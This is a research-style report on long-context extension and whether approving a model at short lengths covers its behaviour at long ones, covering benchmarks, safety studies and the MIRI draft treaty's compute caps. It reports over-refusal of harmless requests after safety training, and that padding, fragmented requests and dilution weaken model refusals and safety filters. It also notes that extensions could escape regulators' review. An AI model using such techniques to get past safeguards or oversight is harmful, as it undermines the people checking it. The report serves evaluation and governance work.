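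φ(q)·[Σ φ(k)vᵀ] / φ(q)·[Σ φ(k)]

Neither sum depends on the query, so the model can keep running totals and discard the individual keys and values. In a head of width 128, if φ keeps that width, the totals contain about 16,500 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary cache for the same head holds 256 million numbers at a million tokens. All the earlier text has to share this fixed space, though, so distant details can blur together. Hybrid models keep some layers of full attention for exact lookup.

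### What a comparison with the original would show

An examiner could compare the approved model with a changed version by checking their code, their lists of trained parameters and the values of the original weights. For the changes to existing models, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Change | Code | Parameter list | Original weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaRoPE, rest frozen | New rotation table and scaling | About 18,000 extra numbers in Llama 3 8B | Identical |
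| DroPE | Rotation removed | Same | Changed |
| Sparse attention, after the first stage | Indexer added | New indexer weights | Identical |
| Sparse attention, finished | Indexer and selector in use | New indexer weights | Changed |
| Full attention to linear attention, simplest form | New formula | Same | Usually changed by retraining |

DroPE does not change the parameter list, because RoPE has no trained weights to remove. Its training records would also look normal, since every sequence has the original length. The longer runs on SmolLM-360M are easier to detect, because Gelberg and colleagues also normalised queries and keys to keep training stable.

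Adding a component to a model can leave its output unchanged. After the first stage of DeepSeek's procedure, the model contains an indexer, but the main attention doesn't use it yet, so the output stays the same. AdaRoPE keeps the original weights but, like YaRN, changes the output even on short prompts.

V4.1-Flash also has two changes that an examiner could easily miss. DeepSeek introduced the first during post-training. One layer in the second half of the network selects 16,384 candidate positions, and later layers that make their own selections choose their 512 entries only from those candidates. The restriction reuses scores that the model already computes, so it apparently needs no new weights. But if the candidates don't include a distant passage, the later layers can't select it.

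The second change is in the software that runs the model. When a user returns to an earlier conversation, the server may have to rebuild the sliding-window part of the cache. An exact rebuild reprocesses one window of tokens for each layer, because each layer's window depends on the one below. DeepSeek's software reprocesses only one window in total, so the result is approximate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a negligible loss of performance, but the approximation would not appear in the weights or the parameter list.

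V4 has no original model to compare it with, so an examiner would depend on the written design. *DeepSeek-V4* omits some details and refers readers to the published code for an unambiguous account. An approval based on the text alone could therefore apply to several different models.

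## What new behaviour have longer contexts made possible?

With longer contexts, models have learned sizeable tasks, such as translating a language that is almost absent from the web or sorting messages into 150 categories, using only examples or instructions in the input and with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Longer windows also leave room for extended reasoning and jobs that take hours.

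How such behaviour affects an earlier approval depends on where it comes from. There are three possible sources:

- **The original weights.** The model could already do the task, and the longer window only gives it more material to work with. It should then manage the same task with a shorter, well-chosen input, so short tests could have revealed the ability.
- **The extension training.** The original model fails even when everything it needs fits in its window, and the extended model succeeds. The examiner would have to test the new weights.
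- **The input.** The same weights fail without certain material and succeed with it. Tests of the model alone would miss the ability, because a user can supply the material after the approval.

A model's behaviour can have more than one source. For example, a model that translates may get its general skill from its weights and its vocabulary from a dictionary in the prompt.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

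Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. It has almost no online presence, so a model that translates it has to rely mainly on the prompt. Tanzer and colleagues built the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book around this. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the benchmark's materials as a grammar of the language, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences.

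In February 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn to translate Kalamang from reference materials in its prompt. The benchmark uses chrF, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier model scored 45.8 from English into Kalamang, using workarounds for its shorter window. A linguist scored 57.0 on the same task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 with the entire grammar in its prompt.

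Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, gave a figure of 58.3 in the first announcement, which is quoted in the LessWrong post *the one and a half gemini*. He added that the model's translations were almost random without the materials. Google's *Our next-generation model* describes the result as a new skill learned from a long prompt, "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

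The claim met scepticism at once. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a critic who asked whether any of the language's 200 or so speakers had judged the translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) also point out that each direction of the test had only 50 sentences, all short and easy, and that the human translator may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. The translator, who wasn't fluent, later rated both Gemini's translations and their own.

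Even so, the weights were the same in both cases, so the difference between near-random output and a score in the fifties suggests that the model's knowledge of Kalamang came from the input. It doesn't show whether the model needed long-context training to use that input. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) gives Gemini's previous window as 32,000 tokens, but the earlier model differed in other ways too.

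Sometimes the test is possible only with an extended context window. *SIEVE* (2026) rescaled a model's rotary encoding so that the model could take a 50,000-token version of the grammar as input.

### Did the explanations or the examples help?

A grammar book contains explanations of the language and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. They combined the two test sets into one of 100 sentences and scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

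| Material in the prompt | Length in words and punctuation marks | Into Kalamang | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples chosen to match each sentence | about 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
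| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Translations into English were slightly better with the examples alone than with the whole book. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid the examples out neatly with word-by-word glosses.

The explanations alone still scored about twice as high as an empty prompt. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because scores across all the prompts closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the material. This correlation doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, but it leaves little of the improvement to credit to them.

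The 800-word prompts contained up to five examples for each word of the sentence being translated, chosen by a search program. They scored higher than prompts containing the whole book for translation into Kalamang, and came within a point of them for translation into English. A model with a short window could therefore get much of the apparent benefit of a long one, as long as other software found the right examples. Aycock and colleagues got a similar score into Kalamang, 34.2, without long context by fine-tuning a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs for an hour on one GPU.

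Gemini made some use of grammar in other tasks. Adding a list of Kalamang's standard features, such as its word order, to the examples improved Gemini's accuracy in telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one by up to 3 points.

Later work mostly supports the critique. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a follow-up on 16 languages that produced "almost usable" translations into English from dictionary entries and a full grammar. But Shaw and colleagues report that the model in that follow-up did better with only the dictionary and the sentence pairs in all but three cases.

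When the Kalamang test was repeated on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a million-token window, the model scored 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error.

Shaw and colleagues then tried Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but few digital resources. They scanned a 373-page grammar of more than 300,000 tokens that had never been digitised, and had native speakers translate new, more natural sentences as a reference. GPT-4.1 did far worse on Kanuri than on Kalamang. On sentences built around dictionary words, its chrF score was 13.6 with no materials, 17.7 with the grammar and dictionary, and 19.2 with the sentence pairs and dictionary. A linguist working from the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3.

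Native speakers also compared the translations with those of other native speakers, on a scale where 100% would mean the two were indistinguishable. With the sentence pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 15% for fluency, and the linguist scored 12%. The model matched a person working from reference books, as Google had claimed, but neither translated realistic sentences well.

Models may have some ability to apply written rules, but it breaks down as the rules multiply. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests this with artificial languages whose complete grammar is in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences got longer. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites evidence that finding the relevant rule and handling complex rules are both bottlenecks.

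*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning brings out a model's ability to translate an unseen language using dictionary entries, example sentences and a short grammar passage in the prompt. If so, a model could get better at learning from its input without any change to its context window.

### Learning from thousands of examples

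Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) test window length more cleanly in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* by comparing three versions of Llama 2 7B. One had the native window of 4,096 tokens (4K), and other developers had fine-tuned the remaining two to extend their windows to 32K and 80K. The models had to sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories. Each prompt contained correctly labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify.

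An example from the banking dataset takes about 27 tokens. The native window holds at most about 150 examples, or roughly two for each of the 77 categories, while the 80K window holds about 2,900. The table gives each version's best accuracy, in per cent. For the last column, a search program chose the examples most similar to the new text.

| Dataset | Categories | 4K, random examples | 32K, random | 80K, random | 4K, similar examples |
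| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

When examples were chosen at random, longer windows helped most on the datasets with many categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the 80K version's accuracy by 36.8 points on average, and performance kept rising past 2,000 examples.

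However, the original model did better than the 80K version on four of the five datasets when it had examples similar to the new text instead of random ones. It could therefore already classify by analogy before the extension. The longer window mainly replaced the search program that found similar examples, because a large random set usually contains at least one.

Bertsch and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the same data. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On most datasets, LoRA never matched in-context learning, even when trained on more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best results, but only with far more data. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

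A user with a long context window can get much of the effect of fine-tuning by putting examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. But the model then has to attend to those examples every time it answers, which takes more computation. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if running costs matter.

They next tested whether the examples have to be processed together. They divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The new text could still attend to everything. With blocks of 50 examples, this method recovered 95% of the accuracy of full attention on Banking-77, although each example could attend to at most 199 others.

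Each example needs others in its block, since accuracy was near zero with blocks of fewer than 10. The examples also need variety, as grouping 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by category cut accuracy by 25.7 points. But once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model mostly looks up relevant examples when it answers, rather than combining them all into a general rule.

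The block pattern leaves out most pairs of tokens, which changes the model's operations but has almost no effect on its behaviour on this task. Lengthening the window with full attention changes accuracy by tens of points while keeping the operations the same. An approval that depended only on operations would therefore flag the block pattern, even though it has the smaller effect.

Other tasks depend more on the whole set of examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To measure how much a task depends on similar examples, they removed either the 10% of examples least similar to the new text or the 10% most similar, and compared the scores:

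ratio = score without the least similar / score without the most similar

A ratio well above 1 means the model relies on a few close matches. The ratio, averaged over seven prompt lengths, was high for classification but close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation.

Adding more examples to the prompt steadily improved classification and, with diminishing returns, summarisation. Translation and science questions showed no clear trend. Mathematics improved only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong. On tasks with ratios near 1, many models got worse at just 16,000 tokens, and all of them declined between 32,000 and 128,000. Some of the longer prompts repeated examples to fill the space, so the extra length didn't always add information.

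These tasks are more likely to require an ability that depends on long-context training, since a few well-chosen examples can't replace the full set. But Zou and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after an extension, so their results can't confirm that the ability depends on this training.

Stronger models may also have less to gain on easy tasks. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose but soon levelled off, and part of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably use long inputs better, judging by Gemini 4 Neon's result on long-text reasoning.

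In 2024, developers reported that very long inputs could weaken a model's trained refusals, and that the effect grew with input length.

### Longer reasoning and longer jobs

A short window limits how much reasoning a model can write out before it answers. LLaMA's 2,048-token window holds about 1,500 words, including the question. Models that work through a problem step by step can write much more than that.

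Epoch AI argues that long windows also matter for training models with reinforcement learning. They allow longer attempts at a task, which helps when success is rare and comes only after many steps. The models that check the answers need long windows too, because they have to read the attempts and reason about them.

Epoch AI estimates how much work fits in a context window for agents that carry out tasks by using a computer. It assumes two screenshots per second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second.

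| Window | Computer work it can hold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | about half an hour |
| 10 million | about six hours |
| 10 billion | about eight months |

Text takes far less space. Epoch AI estimates that a person at work reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks the equivalent of another 60,000, which comes to roughly 35 million tokens a year.

An agent can work for longer than the table suggests if it takes fewer screenshots, reads text instead, or replaces old material with a summary. The context window therefore limits how much an agent can consider at any one step, but not how long it can work.

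Epoch AI claims that very long windows could let models keep learning after deployment. An agent that kept months of work in its context could consult its earlier mistakes and corrections. Summaries lose much of the practical detail that a worker picks up, but a larger window would have room for fuller notes, which the model could reorganise when idle. This is a forecast, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the costs could be prohibitive without better hardware and algorithms.

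Window size alone evidently isn't enough for long tasks. In Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending machine business, some models strayed from the task and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Users also report that models give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so starting again works better.

Epoch AI credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent improvement in how models use their contexts. This suggests that sustained work depends heavily on training, though that training includes much more than context extension. No experiment here compares the same agent with and without long-context training, and recipes such as K2-Horizon's add new data while extending the window, so the two effects can't be separated.

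If an agent learns on the job, its input also becomes a source of new abilities. An examiner could test how a model responds to a particular grammar book or set of examples, but not how it responds to the notes and corrections an agent accumulates over months, because those don't exist yet when the examiner approves the design.

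## Does approval at short lengths tell us how a model behaves at long ones?

Tests on short inputs are a poor guide to how a model handles long ones. Models with nearly identical scores on short inputs can differ widely once developers extend their context windows, and a model can refuse a larger or smaller share of requests as the input grows. Few studies test the same model before and after extension, so it is less clear how much the extension itself causes these differences.

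### Similar before the extension, different after it

Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, built OlmPool, a set of 26 models with about seven billion weights each, to find out why some designs extend better than others. According to *Cracks in the Foundation*, the researchers trained every model on 140 billion tokens, changed its RoPE base, and then trained it on another 10 billion tokens at a sequence length of 65,536 (64K). They used the same data, data order and learning schedule for every model. The models differed mainly in four design choices, each of which appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The last column gives the approximate loss from each choice alone, in points on the long-context benchmark HELMET.

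| Choice | What it does | Why developers make it | Loss at 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QK norm | Rescales queries and keys to a standard size | More stable training | 4 to 6, including a change in the order of steps |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share keys and values | Smaller KV cache | 2 in the Llama 3 design |
| Sliding windows | Limits three layers in four to the last 4,096 tokens | Smaller KV cache | 1 |
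| Shorter pretraining | Uses sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 | Faster training | 1 to 2 |

QK norm divides a query or key by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned numbers, so a query with unusually large entries no longer produces unusually large attention scores. The paper calls all four choices architectural, but the length of the pretraining sequences is part of the recipe. A design document that covered only operations and shapes would omit it.

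HELMET tests retrieval, question answering and learning from examples. After the extension, scores on 32K-token inputs ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The Llama 3 design scored 52.4, while the Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 designs scored about 47. The design choices lowered scores more in combination. Sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of nine points in models with it. The lowest-scoring model combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and QK norm.

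Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The set includes four pairs of models that differ only in their random starting weights, and within each pair the scores at 32K differ by 1.2 to 4.5 points. That is more than the estimated drop in score from sliding windows alone, but far less than the 26.5 points between the best and worst models.

The researchers then checked what could have predicted the scores at long lengths. They used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for.

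| Predictor | R² with HELMET at 32K |
| --- | --- |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Prediction error at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| HELMET at 8K, before the extension | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, the best of 11 text samples | 0.39 |
| Number of the four choices present | 0.67 |

Short benchmarks predicted long-context performance poorly in OlmPool partly because the models were so similar. They shared the same data and almost the same design, and their short scores were so close that random starting weights alone could account for up to 58% of the range. Short tests would probably predict more across models of very different ability. But an examiner who has approved one design and is reviewing a close variant faces the same situation as in OlmPool, where models with similar short scores performed differently at long lengths.

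Counting the four choices predicted the models' scores much better than any short test did, and R² was still 0.61 when each model's score was predicted from a fit to the other 25. The count isn't a general rule, because it comes from a narrow range of designs and can't be applied to a model like DeepSeek-V4, which compresses its keys and values.

More training didn't remove the differences between designs. When three designs were extended with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens, the worst design scored lower after 50 billion than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The gap between two designs also persisted when pretraining continued to 2 trillion tokens, and three designs kept their ranking when extended with YaRN instead.

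Ai2's blog post *OlmPool* (2026) recommends a trial extension early in pretraining, which reveals a weak design after a fraction of the full training. For a model like Olmo 3, trained on roughly six trillion tokens, the trial would take 140 billion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion of extension, or about 2.5% of the total. An examiner could ask for such a trial before approving a design, but it would test only ability. OlmPool's models have had no safety training, so they can't show whether refusals survive an extension.

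### Refusals at up to 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks and harmless counterparts, to measure refusals in agents with simulated tools such as a search engine. They padded the input with between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would more likely be due to length than to difficulty. The table gives results with random tokens placed after the task.

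| Model | Stated window | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200K | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Dropped sharply between 50K and 100K, and reached zero at 200K | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
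| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10K, not tested further | Stayed very high |

The abstract reports that performance fell by more than half at 100,000 tokens, but this applies at most to the first two models. The paper is also inconsistent about Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives about 10%, while the main text gives half the original rate, which would be about 40%. On either figure, the short test was misleading, because Grok refused far more often than GPT-4.1-nano without padding but no more often at 200,000 tokens.

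A model that completes fewer harmful tasks isn't necessarily safer. GPT-4.1-nano completed a third as many harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but it also failed half of the harmless tasks it had managed before. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it did about equally well on both kinds. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after starting the task, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool. The hosting companies' filters may also have affected the results.

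A newer experiment shows that a model can decline to answer for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about an invented world described in up to 512,000 tokens of text. Their recall stayed close to perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. In 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text, no model made up an answer. But near the limit of each model's context window, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from zero to between 79% and 90%. The questions were harmless, so a count of refusals alone would have made the models look more cautious about harm. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

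The kind of padding and its position matter too. In the AgentHarm experiment, GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest number of harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction and the smallest number when it described other tasks. Both its performance and Grok's declined more slowly when the padding came before the task instead of after it. A test with one kind of padding in one position therefore doesn't establish how a model behaves at that length in general.

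### Length or content?

Long inputs in everyday use usually contain material related to the request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases with 1,543 documents, averaging 5,424 words, each paired with an instruction that invites an unsafe answer on the document's subject. It compares the share of safe answers with and without the document.

All 16 models gave fewer safe answers with documents than without them. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 89.9% to 77.7%. Scores without documents were also a poor guide to how the models ranked with them. Llama 3.1 8B ranked second among the eight open models without documents, at 74.2%, and seventh with them, at 13.4%.

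Part of the drop comes from the scoring. For the long score, the researchers put the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted the model as safe only if both answers were. If the document didn't affect how often a model answers safely, and the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 89.9% of the time would pass both 0.899² = 80.8% of the time. The stricter rule could therefore explain most of the decline for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same calculation gives 54% for GPT-4o and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the documents themselves must have affected those models' scores.

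Lu and colleagues tested whether the length or the content was responsible. In one test of four models, they paired the same instructions with random words, documents on other subjects, and the original documents, all at equal length. Every model was least safe with the original documents. In another test, they divided long documents into paragraphs, ranked these by relevance, and built versions of different lengths from the most relevant ones. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little after that.

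A test with short prompts could therefore have missed most of GPT-4o's decline even if its window had never been extended, because 500 words fit easily in any of these models' context windows. The Llama 3.1 results are similar, since the average document is about 7,200 tokens long and the model's window was 8,192 tokens before its extension. Short safety tests often use prompts of one or two sentences, which are far shorter than the native window.

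Length on its own seems to matter less in most models. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that lengthened the harmful material in a prompt while barely changing its meaning. For Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of harmful responses fell slightly, mostly because the repetition confused the models. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose considerably as the text approached the maximum input length. Llama 2 was using its native 4,096-token window, so this kind of change apparently doesn't require an extension.

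A long document can also spread a harmful purpose across several passages, so that no single sentence reveals it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, a 2026 paper, tested two versions of a 7B reasoning model that had received extra safety training. Both responded safely every time when the harmful request was explicit, but less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments. A test made up of explicit requests would have missed this weakness. The extra training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

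An earlier paper, also called *LongSafety* (2024), fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on long safety examples mixed with general long-text data. This improved safety on both long and short inputs more than common safety datasets did. Two models with the same design can therefore behave differently at long lengths if only one had this training, and a description of the architecture wouldn't distinguish them.

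### Safety filters at long lengths

Companies often run a separate, smaller model that checks inputs and outputs for harmful content. If an approval relies on such a filter, the filter has to work at the new length too. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filter configurations by placing a harmful passage in neutral text from Wikipedia. As the total length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages the filters caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Accuracy on harmless text fell by only about one point.

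PolyGuard-7B, the best filter at 256 words, caught 91.9% of harmful passages at that length but 50.3% at 32,768 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B ranked sixth on the shortest texts, catching 83.7%, but first on the longest, catching 68.9%.

The researchers separated the effect of length from that of dilution by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole text. Detection then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when neutral text filled the space. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful passage making up a smaller part of the input. Checking a long text in pieces avoids some of this dilution, and it improved the average result of six filters by 22%. This requires no change to a filter's weights, but the examiner would have to check that the company had switched it on.

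### Separating the extension from the length

Nearly all of these safety studies tested models as their developers released them. When an extended model behaves worse on a long input than on a short one, the cause could be the input's length or the way the developer trained the model to accept it. Comparing the model with its unextended predecessor doesn't separate these causes, because an extension usually involves more training on different data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on harmless datasets, such as school mathematics, made attacks on their safety training succeed more often. Any extension that follows safety training could have the same effect, regardless of sequence length.

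A better experiment would start with one model and make three versions of it.

| Version | Position settings | Further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Native | None |
| Control | Native | The extension's documents, cut into pieces that fit the native window |
| Extended | Rescaled | The same documents at full length |

All three versions would then get the same safety training, or none if the original already had it. On prompts that fit the native window, comparing the original with the control shows the effect of more training, and comparing the control with the extended version shows the effect of the extension. Comparing the extended version's responses to the same requests with and without neutral padding shows the effect of length.

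For example, suppose the original refuses 90% of harmful requests on short prompts, the control 86% and the extended version 85%. If the extended version refuses only 60% with 100,000 tokens of padding, then further training lowered the refusal rate by four points, the extension by one and the longer input by 25. Retesting the extended model on short prompts would have revealed only five points of that 30-point drop.

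The experiment would need several random starting points, since OlmPool's paired models show how much chance can affect results. Testing all three models at several lengths inside the original model's native window could show whether behaviour changes faster with length in the extended version. The experiment can't measure the effect of long inputs on the original model, which wouldn't produce usable text far beyond that window.

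The closest published comparison is in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which extended Llama 2 with 400 billion tokens of further training and a RoPE base of 500,000. The paper compared the 70B chat version with the original Llama 2 Chat on three short tests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 64.1% to 61.0%. This is a difference of 26 of the 817 answers, which could be chance. Toxic output was close to zero in both models, and a measure of bias barely changed.

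The team also gave the extended model long conversations followed by requests for harmful content. They found no significant added risk over the original, but they judged the answers by hand and published no figures. The result is mildly reassuring for a fourfold extension of an old model. However, the two chat models also differed in their instruction training, and the team had no control model given the same further training at short lengths.

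Xiong and colleagues ran some of the necessary controls for ability. They trained four copies of Llama 2 7B on the same 80 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,768 tokens, with a different position encoding in each copy. The choice of encoding hardly affected scores on the MMLU exam, a short test, which ranged from 45.7% to 46.2%. In another comparison, training on data with most of the long texts removed still produced most of the improvement on long tasks. Repeating these controls while measuring refusals would answer much of the examiner's question.

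Researchers could start with OlmPool, because Ai2 released every model's weights from before and after the extension. They could give both versions of each of the 26 models the same safety training and compare them, although these models trained on too little text to represent current commercial ones. A developer who extends a model before post-training could run the test on a current system, since the unextended weights exist at that stage. The main extra work would be training the control and repeating the post-training on the control and the unextended model.

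## Would existing or proposed rules treat an extended model as a new one?

Existing and proposed rules mostly would not treat an extended model as a new one, because they tend to measure a change by the computation it takes, and a developer can lengthen a context window using very little computation. Some rules also depend on who makes the change. The proposal closest to a list of vetted designs would let many extensions go ahead without a report, although it could restrict research into new extension methods.

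### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor AI chips and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

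The caps count the arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³, if the run is post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Post-training here includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. The caps are low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

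Before a run in the monitored band, the developer must hand over all the training code, give access to the data and estimate the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist", and they must approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body maintains the list, and it can also test the model and pause the run if the results are worrying.

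Under the draft, every run in the monitored band would need its own approval, even if it used only techniques on the approved list. Later models would therefore still be examined, whereas approval of a vetted design would spare them that. Listing a technique wouldn't certify that it is safe. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to look for unlisted techniques because these would be evidence of restricted research. The draft doesn't name any approved techniques, so the technical body would have to decide whether to include YaRN.

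MIRI's proposal developed from an earlier treaty text, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article IV of that text has the same reporting band but no list of techniques, and it allows a run to go ahead if the authorities don't respond within 30 days.

### How much computation an extension takes

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Attention adds about 6·n·d operations per token in each layer, where n is the sequence length and d is the width of a token's vector. This counts only the token pairs that the mask allows.

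Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of width 4,096. For the YaRN extension, which used sequences of 65,536 tokens, the cost per token was:

weights: 6 × 6.7 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁰

attention: 6 × 65,536 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁰

The total is 9.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ for the run's 1.68 billion tokens. This is consistent with the 256 GPU-hours that Peng and colleagues report, which allow at most 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations at an A100's top speed of 312 trillion per second.

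The extension therefore uses about 1/65 of the compute at which monitoring would begin. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 GPUs unmonitored, a size that MIRI's *Summary* compares to a well-funded university lab's cluster. At the speed the draft assumes, a 16-GPU cluster would finish the YaRN run in less than three hours.

Larger extensions reach the caps. The table applies the draft's limits to several changes described earlier, assuming the models existed before the agreement.

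| Change | Operations | Under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B extended to 64K with YaRN | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | No report |
| Llama 3 8B extended to 128K with 8 billion tokens, as in ChatQA 2 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | No report |
| Llama 2 7B trained on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 32,768 | 2.6 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| Sparse attention added to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | At least 2.1 × 10²³ | Prohibited |
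| Llama 3.1 405B extended with 800 billion tokens | At least 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The last two figures leave out attention, and the DeepSeek figure counts only the 37 billion weights that the model uses for each token.

A model built after the agreement could also gain a longer window without a fresh examination. Training a new model like Llama 2 7B from scratch takes about 8.7 × 10²² operations, so inspectors would have to approve the run. The technical body could then test the model with its 4,096-token window. The next day, the developer could extend the window to 65,536 tokens without telling anyone. If the extension had been the last stage of the declared run, the inspectors would have seen its code and data. The draft's articles on definitions and on training apply their limits to each run, and they don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together.

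### Rescaling, new methods and faster software

Applying YaRN to a finished model through its settings would not need approval, because it involves no training. The draft defines the "methods used to create frontier models" broadly but excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. *Article II* of the earlier treaty text contains the same exception.

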